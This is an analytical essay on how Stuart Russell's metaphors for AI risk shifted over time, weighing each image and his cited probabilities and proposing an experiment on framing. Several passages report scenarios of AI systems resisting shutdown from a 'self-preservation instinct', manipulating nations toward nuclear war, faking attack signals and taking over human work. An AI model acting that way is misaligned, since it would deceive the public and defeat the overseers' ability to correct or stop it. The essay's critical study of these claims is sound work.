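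Russell has made at least one argument to different audiences over the years. He told the Senate in 2023 that an AI system that harms people "is simply not good AI". Two years later, at a conference in Shanghai, he told the Chinese business news service Yicai that AI people can trust to act safely is "the only technology that has value", as Jin reported in *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First* (2025). Each audience worried about falling behind the other's country, and he gave both the same reason not to treat safety as a handicap.

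### Machines that imitate people

In the newer explanation, LLMs absorb goals from the human writing they imitate. Russell wrote in his testimony that an LLM may properly pursue human goals "on behalf of humans, but not on its own behalf", a distinction he left out of his short statement to the senators. For example, a model that has read thousands of job applications should help a user get promoted without wanting to be promoted itself. Training a model to produce similar applications doesn't obviously teach it the difference.

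Unlike the King Midas problem, this gives Russell a reason to expect machines to have recognisably human ambitions, such as a wish for power. But it applies only to machines that could pick up such ambitions from training on human behaviour, whereas people could give an incomplete objective to any capable machine.

Some of his disaster stories have changed in a similar way. In his first Reith Lecture, he described a machine that used up oxygen as a side effect of cleaning the oceans. In a late 2026 interview with NDTV, he said machines that see people as a threat might remove all the oxygen to kill them, and would probably enjoy not rusting.

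Over time, Russell's examples shifted from harm that AI causes by accident to harm that it plans. He warned the Senate in writing that chatbots might gradually make people more hostile to China, making nuclear war more likely "for no good reason". In September 2026 he told NDTV that if a nuclear war were in an AI system's interest, the system could make Americans and Chinese hate and fear each other and fake the signals of an attack.

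Russell justified this to NDTV by saying that AI systems have "a very strong self-preservation instinct", which people know about from observation and, to some extent, measurement. He didn't say which measurements he meant. The robot in the off-switch game needs no such instinct, because it resists only to finish its task. When a language model resists being shut down, a tester can't easily tell whether it is protecting its task or copying the many fictional machines that fight for their lives. Uncertainty about the task might stop a model from protecting it, but copied behavior might need different training. The word "instinct" also evokes the film villain image that Russell had tried to dispel in 2021.

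### Apes, a cliff and a revolver

In the same interview, Russell suggested that superintelligent machines might turn off the Sun for a few days, leaving the Earth "a frozen ball of nitrogen and oxygen" and everyone dead in about 72 hours. The atmosphere would not freeze that fast. The Earth gives off about 240 watts of heat per square metre, which without sunlight would cool the atmosphere by roughly 2°C a day on average, even if the oceans supplied no warmth, and nitrogen freezes at −210°C. Russell probably meant only that such machines could do things nobody can foresee, but an error this easy to check gives sceptics a reason to dismiss the rest of his argument.

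His comparison with apes explains why greater intelligence brings power, and it better explains why it is unreasonable to demand an exact account of a catastrophe before taking the risk seriously. *Human Compatible* calls it the "gorilla problem". The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, and gorillas now survive only as long as humans let them. In 2026 he used the example of chimpanzees, which could not understand how humans might wipe them out.

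The chimpanzee comparison does not explain why the more intelligent side would do any harm. Russell's example was nuclear weapons, but humans have threatened chimpanzees mainly by hunting them and clearing their forests. A farmer who clears a forest usually has nothing against chimpanzees and is pursuing another objective, much like the machine that cleans the oceans. So the comparison doesn't require machines to have fixed objectives, but it is more convincing if they do. It also leaves out the main source of hope in Russell's research, which is that people can choose how to design their machines, while chimpanzees had no say in the design of humans.

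In January 2025 Russell wrote in *Newsweek* that the AGI race was "a race towards the edge of a cliff", and in September 2026 he used the cliff again to dismiss proposals to merely slow down. The metaphor explains how companies can compete for something that would ruin the winner as well. It applies to any dangerous machine, whatever its objective.

But the image makes slowing down look more pointless than it is. If the cliff is ten miles away, the driver reaches it in 10 minutes at 60 miles an hour and in 15 at 40. If the passengers need 12 minutes to fix the brakes, the lower speed saves them. Russell had described a race between general-purpose AI and a way to make it safe, and slowing AI development helps in that race as long as safety research continues at full speed. The image also leaves out that nobody knows which AI model would be the first one too dangerous to build, whereas people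 can see the edge of a cliff.

The Russian roulette metaphor adds the idea that some people are risking the lives of others. In an interview in New Delhi on 17 February 2026, quoted in The Straits Times' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, Russell said that letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was "a total dereliction of duty" by governments. Fortune ran the story the next day as Bove's *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (2026), a headline that mentions the executives but not the governments.

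This image concerns consent. It has nothing to do with fixed objectives either, and would apply equally to a laboratory handling a deadly virus. It also makes the risk look better understood than it is. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers has about a 17 per cent chance of killing, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chances with AI. If five companies each took a separate one-in-six risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 60 per cent, but it would still be 17 per cent if all five used the same method and it was either safe or fatal for everyone. The image doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. It also leaves out any benefit to the people at risk, although Russell has valued success at 14 quadrillion dollars.

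### Surrendering decisions slowly

NDTV asked Russell whether people would lose control suddenly or gradually, and he said it could be either. In the gradual case he described, an office worker teaches an AI system to do her work, her colleagues do the same, and eventually the company dismisses them and the system runs the office. People who do less thinking become worse at it and depend even more on the machines, which Russell called a vicious cycle. He said people were already handing over more and more of their civilisation's work.

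He had described an enfeebled humanity to radio listeners in 2021 and set the subject aside for the senators in 2023, but he now presented it as one of two main ways to lose control. He no longer needed to refer to a distant future, because many viewers had used a chatbot to write something they would once have written themselves.

This image depends less on fixed objectives than his other later ones. Every machine in the story could do what its user wants. An assistance game might even speed up the process, because an owner will rely more on a machine that learns her wishes well, unless it also learns that she wants to keep her skills.

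In New Delhi, Russell gave a related explanation for job losses. "We are creating human imitators," he told The Straits Times, and the natural use for an imitator is to replace the person. He thought back-office jobs in India were especially at risk. Fears of AI had just sent shares in the country's outsourcing companies plunging. Imitation now explains both why machines might have goals and why employers might replace workers with them, which connects unemployment with the problem of control more closely than the lectures did.

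But saying that "we" surrender decisions hides who makes them. The office worker may teach the machine because her manager orders her to, not because she has grown too lazy to do her job. If so, a union would help her more than training to keep up her own skills. A machine can also be good at a task without being in charge. Russell's example for universities was that AI systems are already better mathematicians than all the professors. Even if that is true, a machine that proves theorems does not decide whom the department hires or what it teaches. People give up control when they stop checking the machine's decisions or can no longer reverse them. A measure of the slow surrender would have to count those cases rather than the tasks machines do well.

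### The company chiefs' numbers

In 2021, Russell quoted Turing to support his warning. In his written testimony of 2023, he added the one-sentence statement, signed by researchers and company chiefs, that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Neither gave a probability. In 2026, he told NDTV that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta estimated a "10 to 20, 30, even 50 per cent chance of extinction" if they succeeded. He did not say who had given which figure.

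*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), a press article reposted on a blog, attributes a figure of 25 per cent to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 10 per cent to Sundar Pichai of Google and, from the year before, 20 per cent to Elon Musk. All three figures are below 30 per cent.

The article also describes Amodei's 25 per cent as the probability that AI would cause "catastrophic harm to humanity". That could include a disaster that kills a hundred million people, so his probability of extinction may be much lower. Russell's version adds the condition that the companies succeed. For example, someone who sees a 40 per cent chance that anyone builds superintelligence by 2040, and a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe if they do, would put the risk from superintelligence by 2040 at 10 per cent. Readers need to know the event, the condition and the period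 before they can compare or average two such estimates.

The company chiefs are not independent witnesses either. They have read many of the same arguments, and Musk sat on the Future of Life Institute's advisory board with Russell. If Russell's warnings helped persuade some of them, he is partly repeating his own argument when he quotes them.

A company chief who publicly puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, and carries on, is by his own estimate taking a risk that no regulator would accept from any other industry. Even if the true risk is far lower, that is a good reason for governments to demand the company's evidence. But his estimate isn't evidence that the risk is 10 per cent, and it can't support much arithmetic. In the 2025 article, Russell used the nuclear industry's limits to conclude that AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Two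 months later, in New Delhi, he put the factor at 10 to 50 million.

Relying on the chiefs has another drawback. In the Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Russell can answer that Turing had no shares in AI companies, but that answer becomes less convincing each time he cites people who do.

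He also told The Straits Times that he believed the heads of the main companies each wanted to disarm but couldn't do so alone, because their investors would fire them. Some had said so publicly and others had told him privately. The 2025 statement on superintelligence gave them a way to support disarming together, since its proposed ban would also have bound their rivals. According to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, neither Altman nor Amodei signed. They may have objected to the terms or feared how their investors would react, but the fact that they didn't sign is a reason to be careful with private assurances that only Russell has heard.

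### Does the choice of image change what people think?

The image Russell chose can affect what his audience blames. A writer for Tomorrow's Company, a British business think tank, heard about Midas in the first Reith Lecture, concluded that the issue with AI "isn't its power" but the objectives people set, and went on to blame companies for their narrow focus. This is a fair reading of the Midas story, but for Russell the machine's power is half the problem, since a weak machine with a bad objective does little damage. Someone who had heard about chimpanzees instead would hardly have overlooked the machine's power.

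One listener can't show how the public responds, but YouGov's two polls on the pause give some idea of how much presentation matters. In the randomised poll, reading the technology leaders' warning seemed to raise support by four percentage points compared with reading nothing. But support among people who read that warning differed by eight points between the two polls.

The randomised poll was also too small to detect a modest effect. With about 333 people per version, YouGov had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of around 11 points. To detect a five-point difference as reliably, it would have needed about 1,500 people per version. The poll therefore rules out a very large effect of that particular warning but provides little evidence about smaller ones.

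Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments on distraction suggest that reading a few headlines about existential risk can change people's opinions slightly, at least for the few minutes before they answer.

Neither YouGov nor Hoes and Gilardi compared one explanation of the danger with another. To compare Russell's explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to read a short passage about King Midas, the race to the cliff, Russian roulette or the slow surrender, or to read nothing. The passages would need to be equally long, name the same speaker and describe an equally bad outcome. Otherwise the Russian roulette passage might have a larger effect than the slow surrender passage only because it describes more deaths. With 1,500 people in each of the five groups, the experiment would need 7,500 participants.

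The researchers should ask participants how worried they are, who ought to act, and which remedy they would support, because the table of Russell's three occasions suggests that his images differ most in who seems responsible. The Midas story might increase support for research and the revolver support for regulation, even if both worried people equally. Asking again a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

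Russell told The Straits Times that he sensed a growing backlash against AI, especially among younger people, who were resisting its "dehumanising aspects". If he is right, warnings about the slow surrender may persuade them more than warnings about extinction. He gave no figures to support this impression. Comparing age groups in the experiment could check it, but would require several times as many participants.
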